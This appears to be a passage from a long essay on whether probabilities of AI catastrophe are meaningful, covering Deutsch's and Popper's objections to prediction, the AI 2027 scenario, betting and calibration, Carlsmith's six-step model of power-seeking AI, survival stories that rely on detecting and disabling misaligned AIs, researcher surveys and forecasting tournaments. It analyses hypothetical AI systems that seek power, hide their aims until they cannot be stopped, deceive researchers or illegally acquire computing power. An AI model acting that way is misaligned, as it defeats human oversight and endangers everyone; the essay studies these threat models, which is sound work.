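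Americans with AIDS faced a decision like this in the early 1990s. They could sell their life insurance to investors, who paid cash at once and collected the full sum when the seller died. The right price depended on how long the seller would live, and so partly on whether anyone would find an effective treatment. Effective drug combinations arrived in 1996, many sellers lived years longer than expected, and investors lost heavily. Deutsch could fairly say that the investors had been prophesying. But the patients could not avoid taking a view about future medicine either, whether they kept their policies in the hope of living or sold them and spent the money.

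Deutsch's rule for acting under uncertainty is to follow the best available explanation. He told Walker that he won't step into motorway traffic just because the cars might be holograms. The rule works in that case because people understand very well what a car does to a pedestrian, and the hologram theory explains nothing. A company deciding whether to train a much more powerful AI this year has no comparably good explanation of why the result would be safe or unsafe. Yudkowsky and Soares believe they have one, but most of the field disagrees. Deutsch's rule gives no answer when there is no good explanation to follow, but the company must still either train the AI or not.

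His preferred policy of faster discovery makes prediction harder. He told Walker that people in a static society can foresee their great-great-grandchildren's diseases, provided the society survives, but that the future is opaque in a society that creates knowledge quickly. If he's right, speeding up discovery also reduces how far ahead people can see, including those watching for danger.

### The case against *AI 2027*

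Followers of Deutsch have recently used Popper's argument against *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research, improve one another until they are far beyond human ability and, in one of two endings, kill almost everyone. Brett Hall, who makes podcasts and videos about Deutsch's ideas, discussed it in a long series of videos. These critics object that the scenario predicts future knowledge from present trends, when nobody can derive future explanations from present ones. In their view, conceding that the dates might be wrong doesn't answer the objection, because the scenario still assumes that the discoveries will come.

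Some people who make this argument also predict that AI won't cause long-term unemployment, and that machines won't become creative without a breakthrough in philosophy. These predictions are also claims about the growth of knowledge. People who make the second one often add that language models can only rearrange their training data, which is hard to reconcile with Alexander's report that an OpenAI model has solved Navier–Stokes.

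A commenter on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a post by a sceptic, argues that the scenario rests heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and that critics would do better to challenge those measurements than to dismiss the scenario as "vibes". METR measures the length of software task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as how long the task takes skilled people. In March 2025 the best models managed tasks of about an hour, and METR reported that this figure had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. At that rate, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, around July 2029. If it doubled every four months, which was nearer the recent pace, it would reach that level around August 2027.

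The measurements alone can't show which rate will hold. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the size of that speedup depends partly on ideas nobody has had yet. Popper's argument is a serious objection to this step and a stronger one to the later steps to superintelligence, which the same commenter compares to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to make their models fit. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the ability METR measures will keep rising for another year or two. The commenter expects the concrete details to be wrong even if the direction is right.

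Deutsch has praised a forecast of this sort. He told Walker how much he admired *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that it would not, a claim that met with scorn. Deutsch thinks Amalrik was only five years out and credits him with explaining why the system could not last. In fact, the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and Amalrik had expected a war with China to end it. Although he got the date and much of the mechanism wrong, anyone who had planned for a Soviet collapse on his advice would have been better prepared than those who scorned him.

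Forecasts like these can also change what they describe. In her book *Prophecy*, which she discussed in an interview with Lawfare, the philosopher Carissa Véliz describes technology executives as "the new prophets". An executive who raises billions by forecasting powerful AI can spend the money on making the forecast come true. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, by contrast, write in a footnote that they hope the events in their scenario, *AI 2027*, never happen. If the scenario prompts governments to prevent those events, its forecast will have failed in the way that McDonough thinks Marx's did.

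## What does a probability of AI catastrophe mean?

Readers can check the early steps of *AI 2027* against events as their dates pass. Hubinger's estimate, a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill everyone within ten years, is much harder to check. If people are still here in 2036, he can fairly say that survival was always the likelier outcome, and if they aren't, nobody will be left to check. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". It is hard to see how both statements can be right unless the number means something looser than it appears to.

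### Asteroids and AI

A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, a degree of belief based on what is known. The probability of an asteroid strike can also be a credence, although people usually class it with dice rolls as a physical chance. In February 2025 NASA gave 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. Within a week the figure was close to zero. The asteroid had not changed course, but astronomers had measured its position more precisely, which ruled out most of the orbits it might have been following, including the ones that ended on Earth.

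The long-run rate of asteroid impacts is closer to a physical chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, explain the calculation in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly the frequency falls as the energy rises, and scientists extend that trend to impacts larger than any they have observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an explosion would darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests.

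People could rely on the 3.1% because any competent astronomer with the same measurements would have calculated about the same figure. Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe in this way. Two researchers who have read the same papers and tested the same models can estimate 1% and 50%, and neither can identify an error in the other's calculation.

An estimate of AI risk also differs from an asteroid estimate because it includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes, then work out how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because it wouldn't exist if people did nothing. One person might arrive at 10% by assuming a 50% risk without strict regulation, no risk with it, and a one-in-five chance that governments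 fail to regulate. Another might put the risk at 10% whatever governments do. Only the first person has reason to campaign for regulation, so the 10% figure alone isn't enough to decide what to do. Harford describes a similar problem at a mainframe manufacturer, whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops.

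### Bets and track records

A credence of 0.7 that it will rain means, roughly, that 70p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. This is why credences have to obey the rules of probability. Someone who pays 70p for that ticket and 40p for one that pays £1 if it stays dry spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Credences that avoid sure losses can still be wrong, so they also need to be calibrated, which means that it should rain on about seven in ten of the days a forecaster rates at 70%.

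A single bet shows very little. In a conversation hosted by Walker, Pinker told Deutsch that he had been following a market on whether Harvard's president would be forced to resign by the end of the year. He found the price meaningful because it responded to events. The president resigned on 2 January 2024, so people who had bet that she would go lost by two days, but we can't judge from this whether the price was sensible. Pinker claimed that people with well-calibrated credences make money over a large number of bets.

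An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because a ticket that pays £1 if everyone is dead is worthless even to someone certain of winning. The way round this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But this is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and many people with no fear of AI have borrowed on worse terms. A bet on a 10% risk over a decade would be even harder to distinguish from an ordinary loan. Ignoring interest, the fair terms would be £90 now for £100 in ten years, a difference of about 1% a year, which is much smaller than ordinary changes in interest rates.

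Calibration doesn't help either, because nobody can collect a hundred cases of possible human extinction and count how many ended in it. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. If one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%, they give survival 90% and 99.9%. If humanity survives, the second forecaster will have given that outcome only 1.11 times the probability the first did.

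### Is the number only a state of mind?

Deutsch thinks all of this measures the wrong thing. He told Pinker that putting a number on an expectation is like being asked whether you are very sure and replying that you are very sure. He accepts probabilities for actual random processes, such as the one that brings a particular patient to a particular doctor, so a doctor whose district has many Brazilian immigrants can reasonably think the Zika virus is more likely there. But he thinks it makes no sense to talk of probability when something is already a fact and people just don't know it.

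By that rule, NASA's 3.1% made no sense, because 2024 YR4's course was already set. Deutsch wouldn't want to say that. He makes his exception for rocks from the asteroid belt because good explanations supply the odds, though he told Walker that nobody can estimate them for objects from the distant Oort cloud or another galaxy. This is a different and more sensible rule, under which an explanation must supply the number but the event doesn't have to be random. It also allows for degrees, because explanations can narrow a number down a lot or a little.

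Pinker replied that stating a number is "cognitive hygiene". A forecaster who has to bet on whether a terrorist attack will happen will look up how many there were in the past five years and adjust from there, instead of relying on whichever attack comes most vividly to mind. Deutsch objected that people bet on roulette and horses all their lives without learning to think more clearly. He said prediction markets are a way of making money out of knowledge and have nothing to do with the strength of anyone's feelings. He had once bought shares in Apple when everyone expected it to go bankrupt, because he thought he knew something most people didn't.

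He has a point about roulette, but his purchase of Apple shares weakens his argument. He thought they were cheap at the price he paid, and presumably he would have refused to buy at some higher price. Someone who can say roughly what that higher price is, and what the shares would be worth if the company recovered, has most of what they need to put a number on the probability of recovery, even though that number comes from knowledge, as he says.

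In a 2024 essay on his blog, Alexander defended using probabilities that aren't based on frequencies, partly because they are convenient. People already call things unlikely, very unlikely and extremely unlikely, and a percentage expresses the same judgment with less risk of misunderstanding. He also pointed out that 50% is the right answer both for a fair coin and for a two-way question about which you know nothing. A probability shows which way to lean and by how much, but not how much knowledge it is based on. This is a good defence of using probabilities, but also a reason to be careful with other people's, because a 10% based on years of measurements looks the same as a 10% based on a guess.

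### Guesses without cases or theory

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, but they deny that anyone has a decent basis for assigning one to AI catastrophe. They consider where such a basis might come from.

Most risk estimates come from past cases. A car insurer looks at similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. The choice is harder in politics. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that Greece's possible exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these cases bears on whether anyone will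 build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Without past cases, we can sometimes derive a probability from a theory. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is smashing busts of Napoleon one after another to find a jewel hidden in one of them. No one understands AI systems, or the companies and governments around them, nearly that well. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A government shouldn't restrict what people may do on the basis of a guess, because it owes them a reason they can examine.

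Journalists have also made this complaint. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that Hubinger's 10% makes a wild claim seem scientific and authoritative, as if he knew something the rest of us don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecast that the forecaster can't explain. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities of the events are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore overstate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

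That result depends heavily on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand one-in-a-million events, we would expect about ten of them to happen if 1% were right. Almost certainly none would, and the error would be obvious. It is harder to find a thousand questions that resemble an AI takeover. The resemblance matters because calling every election correctly for twenty years gives others little reason to believe a forecaster who then predicts that aliens will land next summer.

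The objection is strong against any claim to precision, but it doesn't support a low number. Narayanan and Kapoor write that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and the commenter who replied that uncertainty cuts both ways was right to find this odd. Someone who thinks the danger can't be estimated can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. Perhaps it does, but who has to produce the evidence doesn't affect how large the danger is.

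### Could evidence bring the estimates together?

Even if present estimates are guesses, better evidence might improve them. Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising credences. The new odds of one hypothesis against another equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second.

Deutsch accepts the theorem but denies that knowledge grows this way, and he told Walker that Popper and the philosopher David Miller had proved this in the 1980s. Popper and Miller split a hypothesis h into two claims that together are equivalent to it. The first, "h or e", follows from the evidence e. The second, "if e then h", written e→h, is what they regard as everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. The rules of probability then give p(e→h | e) − p(e→h) = −(1 − p(h|e))(1 − p(e)), which is negative, or zero if e was certain beforehand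 or makes h certain. With a die, let h be "it's a six" and e be "it's even". Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, but the probability of "if it's even, it's a six" falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The algebra is correct, but the standard reply is that e→h is not the part of h that goes beyond e. "If it's even, it's a six" counts as true when the die shows one, three or five, though none of these is a six, and its probability falls because the evidence rules those numbers out. Evidence can also support claims about things nobody has observed yet. If a bag contains either only black balls or equal numbers of black and white, drawing a black ball and putting it back raises the probability that the next one will be black.

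A writer who accepts Bayesian reasoning made a more troublesome argument in 2026. The writer calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value on the available evidence. The odds of a known asteroid hitting Earth are canonical because each new measurement moves everyone's estimate towards the same value. The writer argues that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are not canonical, even for ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power.

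Suppose there are two theories of AI. The chance of catastrophe is 80% on the grim theory and 2% on the mild one. Ann thinks the theories are equally likely, so her overall estimate is 41%. Bob gives the grim theory a 10% chance, so his is about 10%. Another year passes, models get better, and there is no catastrophe. If both theories predicted exactly that, neither estimate changes, and a hundred such years would not bring them closer. An observation that was much more likely on the grim theory would. If it was twenty times as likely, Ann's estimate would rise to 76% and Bob's to 56%, and a second observation as strong would raise them to 80% and 78%.

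The writer adds that people with different frameworks may read the same news in opposite ways. When an AI finds hundreds of security holes in widely used software, one person sees a machine that could soon break into anything, and another sees a chance for companies to fix the holes before criminals find them. Their estimates can then differ even more than before.

One critic objected that this proves too much. The critic imagined aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever struck, who see one the size of the Moon heading for them. They have no precedent, but they know enough physics to be alarmed. The writer replied that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. The critic also said that debates about AI depend on facts about algorithms, economics and politics, on which there is a vast amount of evidence, so an ideal reasoner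 with enough patience could resolve them. The writer answered that having a lot of evidence isn't enough, because it has to favour one theory over the other.

The critic has the better case on whether such evidence exists, because theories of AI differ in what they predict about the present. If training tends to give models aims that they hide, researchers should catch models deceiving them, and more often as they get better at looking. If ordinary engineering removes such faults, they should become rarer with each generation of models. The argument does explain why years of progress in AI have produced so little agreement. It also shows that Bob can reject Ann's 41% without being irrational, but not that her figure is meaningless.

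The writer also criticizes the definition on the grounds that no finite stretch of history could show that humanity's loss of control was permanent, because people might always regain it later. This problem matters more to mathematicians than to forecasters, who can ask instead whether any humans will be alive in 2100, or whether any government will be able to shut down the leading AI systems at any time in the 2090s.

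One practical proposal is for people who disagree to name in advance an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and to agree what it would mean if it happened. One suggested event is an AI illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems do the forecasting, could help. Its lowest thresholds are the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from losses of that size. That depends on small AI disasters having the same causes as large ones. If a trading program lost a billion pounds through a bug, we would learn little about the risk from a system that conceals its aims until it can't be stopped.

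### If the loss is infinite

Deutsch also worries about what happens once someone agrees to give a number. He told Pinker that a Bayesian cannot answer zero, because then nothing could ever change their mind. But if you answer one in a million, he said, your opponent has already won. They will say that one in a million is far too high for the end of the human race, that the loss would be infinite, and that you must therefore do everything they ask, whatever the sacrifice.

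The problem with this reasoning is that it treats the loss as infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of losing eight billion lives is equivalent, on average, to 8,000 deaths, which is fewer than occur on the world's roads in three days. That would justify spending some money on prevention, but not everything. If the loss were infinite, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be as bad as a one-in-two chance, and no precaution could be better than another. The argument wouldn't even favour stopping AI, because that might leave humanity without an invention it needed to survive a plague, and a tiny chance of that would be infinitely bad too. Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the argument, which applies to anyone who admits that the catastrophe is possible.

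Even when the stakes are finite, they can be enormous. If humanity might last another million years with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives, and a one-in-a-million risk of it would be equivalent, in expectation, to losing 100 million people. For someone who counts future lives this way, tiny probabilities that nobody can check can justify almost anything, which is a good reason to distrust such probabilities. Hubinger, Ord and Alexander claim much larger ones. At 10%, the expected loss among people alive today is 800 million, and householders insure against fires that are far less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare the version of this argument with infinite stakes to Pascal's wager, accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would call for drastic policies, which is why they care so much about whether the 1% has any basis.

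### Ranges

A person who can't defend a single figure can give a range. Economists do this when their data narrow down a quantity but don't determine its exact value, an approach associated with Charles Manski. If the evidence on AI isn't enough to choose between Ann and Bob, the honest summary is a range from 10% to 41%, or a wider one if other reasonable people's estimates fall outside it.

A range also changes what a person should bet. Someone whose credence runs from 1% to 40% would pay less than 1p for a ticket worth £1 if the catastrophe happens, sell it for more than 40p, and decline every offer in between. Chugg's refusal to bet on any figure makes sense on these terms, though it need not mean that he has no view. Policymakers can check whether a measure is worthwhile across the whole range. An inexpensive precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 0.1% easily meets that standard.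 If a worldwide halt is worthwhile only above 20%, a range of 1% to 40% leaves the question open, while a single figure of 10% would hide that uncertainty by ruling the halt out. Bostrom similarly analyses when to build superintelligence at risks from 1% to 99%, without claiming to know which is right.

Deutsch could also ask where the endpoints of a range come from. Widening the range avoids this question only by making the range less informative. Someone who starts with every probability from zero to one will end with the same range whatever the evidence, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can move a credence of exactly zero or one. A useful range must therefore exclude some probabilities, and whoever proposes it must defend those exclusions. This is still easier than defending a single figure such as 10%, because showing that a risk is above one in a thousand takes much less knowledge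 than showing what the risk is.

Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position when they recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and would help even if it were negligible. The commenter who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high. They should, because policies that help only when the risk is negligible or small don't suit a wide range of estimates.

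### Pinker and Alexander, autumn 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, with money at stake and an audience vote. Pinker declined six days later. He wrote that such debates are a spectator sport, and that he likes bets but not bets on who persuades an audience.

In October Alexander replied by citing some of Pinker's verifiable predictions. In 2022, GPT-3 could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker said he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and Alexander lists much progress since. He was clearly right about the part of the dispute that events could settle, which was how quickly models improve. But his odds of extinction are about whether models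 will kill everyone, and being right about their progress doesn't make him right about that.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this success declines on other kinds of questions. One kind it discusses is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. For governments deciding what to do about AI, a conditional forecast of how much a particular law or treaty would change the risk is more useful than anyone's overall p(doom).

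Four days later Pinker pointed out that Alexander's figures, one in five and one in three, make human extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He meant this to sound absurd, and it does, but the numbers have different origins. Rubio's comes from a betting market, where people who bet correctly will be paid in 2028. Alexander's come from his own judgement, and no market could pay out on human extinction. Robbins, who scored the quarrel in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, gave Pinker a point for his jibe about moods with decimal points and Alexander a point for defending calculation as such. The jibe is a little unfair to Alexander, who was hardly claiming precision when he gave two round figures, one of them two-thirds higher than the other.

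## How are the estimates produced, and how accurate have the forecasters been?

Some forecasters give critics more to examine than a bare figure like Alexander's one in three. They split the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, survey AI researchers, or hold tournaments and score the forecasts.

### Six steps to a takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely AI systems are to permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that can outdo the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans, carry them out, and understand how power over people would help. He divided the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened.

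| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
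| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, is about 5%.

Carlsmith put the probability that safe systems will be hard to build at only 40%. He reasoned that developers select systems by performance and don't directly control their goals, but that fifty years is a long time to learn how, and ordinary testing should expose many faults before a system goes into use. He gave 65% to the trillion dollars of damage, because the least careful companies will use tempting but dangerous systems once they exist, and other companies will feel pressure to follow. He gave 40% to the next step, humanity's permanent disempowerment, because the world might respond effectively after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

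In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes in the probabilities are enough to double the original total. If each of the first five is ten points lower, the total falls to 1.8%, and if each is ten points higher, it rises to 12%. So two people with a modest disagreement of twenty points on each of five questions can end up with estimates more than six times apart.

Carlsmith acknowledges other faults in the method. People estimating the probability of a later step find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems that everyone thought safe have just done a trillion dollars of damage, engineers and regulators are evidently less competent than people had hoped, and the estimated chance of a complete loss of control should rise. Someone making estimates in 2021 may forget this adjustment, which makes the product of the probabilities too low.

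The number of steps also affects the estimate. A cautious person who never puts any step above 90% can't reach an overall probability above 53% with six steps, or 12% with twenty, whatever the evidence. Carlsmith added a version with fewer steps as a check. He also pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six, and would have added a percentage point or two for that. But he also saw reasons the estimate might be too high. He suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and he noted that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

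### Four ways to survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end. They assume that AI will destroy humanity unless one of four things prevents it:

- The science proves too hard, so nobody ever builds an extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AIs have aims that lead them to leave people alone.
- People can reliably detect and disable the ones that don't.

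They see a difficulty with each. AI is attracting large amounts of money and talent, and a ban would have to bind every country even though each would like to win the race. Powerful AIs may compete with people for resources and resent human plans to control them. Monitoring would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail, with each judged on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives every escape a 50% chance of working gets 6.25%. At 10% each the risk is 66%, and at 90% each it is one in 10,000. Giving ranges helps less than one might hope. A pessimist who puts each escape somewhere between 5% and 25% should conclude that the risk is between 32% and 81%. (The paper has 24% for the lower figure, which is what a fifth escape would give.)

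Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that extremely powerful AI will never arrive, because of scientific barriers or a ban. To keep the overall risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% confident that people would survive it if it did arrive. This is a good argument against anyone who is nearly certain of survival and hasn't said why.

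The method pushes estimates of the risk upwards, though, because it counts any possibility outside the four escapes as destruction, whereas Carlsmith's method counts anything outside his six steps as survival. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question gets a risk of 6.25% from the survival stories and 1.6% from Carlsmith's steps. The philosophers mention further escapes, such as rival AIs that hold one another in check, and adding one of these at 50% would halve the 6.25%.

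The two calculations also cover different events. Carlsmith's stops at 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as surviving if AIs hold political power but leave people free in their private lives, which would be a catastrophe in the sense used here if it were permanent.

### One blogger, two years

A blogger in Washington has published this kind of calculation twice. In June 2025 the blogger took eleven claims that Shapira uses in debates, any of which would undermine the case for doom, such as that AGI is a long way off or that intelligence brings moral goodness. Judging each claim in turn, the blogger arrived at a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. The blogger then reduced this by a quarter because earlier predictions of doom had been wrong, by a further four-fifths because expert forecasters expected humanity to survive,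 and by another two-fifths because AI companies and governments didn't seem frightened, which left 2.76%.

In 2026 the blogger repeated the exercise and arrived at 17.42%. The blogger now gave the previous year's figures as 37.5% before the discounts and 3.38% after them. After a year of news, the first figure had risen only to 42.22%, which the old discounts would have reduced to 3.8%. But the blogger had decided that the discounts were a mistake, and instead averaged 42.22% with the expert forecasters' 0.88%, giving the forecasters 60% of the weight. Giving them 80% would have produced 9.1%, and the blogger admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary.

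Less than half a percentage point of the increase came from evidence about AI, and nearly all the rest came from a change of method. A commenter on the first version suspected that the blogger would have chosen different discounts if the undiscounted figure had been different, and the blogger had indeed expected an answer between 1% and 5% before starting. This doesn't discredit the blogger, who showed the working. Anyone who keeps an estimate private could be doing the same thing unnoticed.

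### Asking the researchers

Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, surveys thousands of people to avoid relying on one person's judgement, and its *FAQ* describes how the survey works. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading outlets, paid those who took part, and told them in advance only that the subject was the future of AI progress. About 15% (2,778 people) replied.

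Each respondent got one of three versions of the main question, chosen at random. The simplest asked what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another added "within the next 100 years", and the third concerned only disasters that result from people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. The simplest version had a median of 5%, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its mean as 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that, depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

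In the 2024 survey, over half of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so the median had reached at least 10%. Alexander adds that most respondents were academics with no company ties, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

In 2023, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts convincingly cites this in reply to the worry that frightened researchers are more likely to fill in such surveys. Half the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction, which weakens the complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the framing of the question promotes alarm.

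A result from Ezra Karger and colleagues is harder to dismiss. In 2023 they asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. When they first gave examples of rare events, such as the one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "one in X", the median was roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that a researcher who meant one in 15 million would have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is a fair point about AI researchers, but at least some people evidently have no settled belief about extinction and give answers that depend on how the question is asked.

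Even a perfect survey of AI researchers would measure only what they think, and their expertise is in building AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least worried. This may be because they hadn't heard the arguments, or because the people who study the arguments already found them plausible, and a survey can't separate these explanations.

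### Estimates from individuals

The figures in newspapers mostly come from individuals. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger replied with his estimate, agreed with Coxon, and added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), he also called the risk from existing models low. His estimate is therefore almost entirely about systems that nobody has built, so the good behaviour of today's models would be only weak evidence against it.

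Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other figures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between 10% and 25%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs his own AI company, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton's range was 10% to 50% in 2023, according to Alexander, and has since narrowed to 10% to 20%.

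Many of these people are answering different questions. Hubinger's 10% is the chance that every human dies within ten years. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", and Paul Christiano, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Someone could consistently accept both Hubinger's and Christiano's estimates, for instance by thinking that human-level AI has only a one-in-five chance of arriving in time to kill everyone by 2036.

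### The tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, tested whether argument could bring such estimates closer together. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the resulting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They answered 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

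According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, with hardly any convergence after months of debate. If the groups had disagreed only because each lacked facts the other had, the debate should have closed more of the gap.

The answer also depends heavily on who is in the room:

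| Who answered | The event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | At least 10% |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
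| Audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded | About 50% |

The last two groups chose to attend meetings about catastrophic risk, so their high figures are unsurprising. The superforecasters' low figure may also partly reflect selection, because people earn that title by forecasting well on questions where dramatic change is rare.

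The Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and its latest questions are better designed. In May and June 2026 it asked for separate forecasts for a world where AI progress is slow and one where it is rapid. In the slow world AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid world it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for a disaster in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years:

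| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are more useful than a single figure because they separate two reasons why one expert may be less worried than another. She may expect slower progress, or she may think people could cope with rapid progress. The event itself would not count as a catastrophe as the term is used here.

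The Forecasting Research Institute misreported some forecasts in its first report on the LEAP panel, which *Introducing LEAP* announced. It had asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later judge AI progress, but it presented the answers as the probability of each kind of progress. A forecast that 30% of the panel will say in 2030 that progress was rapid doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 30% chance. Readers spotted the mistake and the Institute corrected it.

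### What the tournament got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The forecasts about AI were poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

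| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

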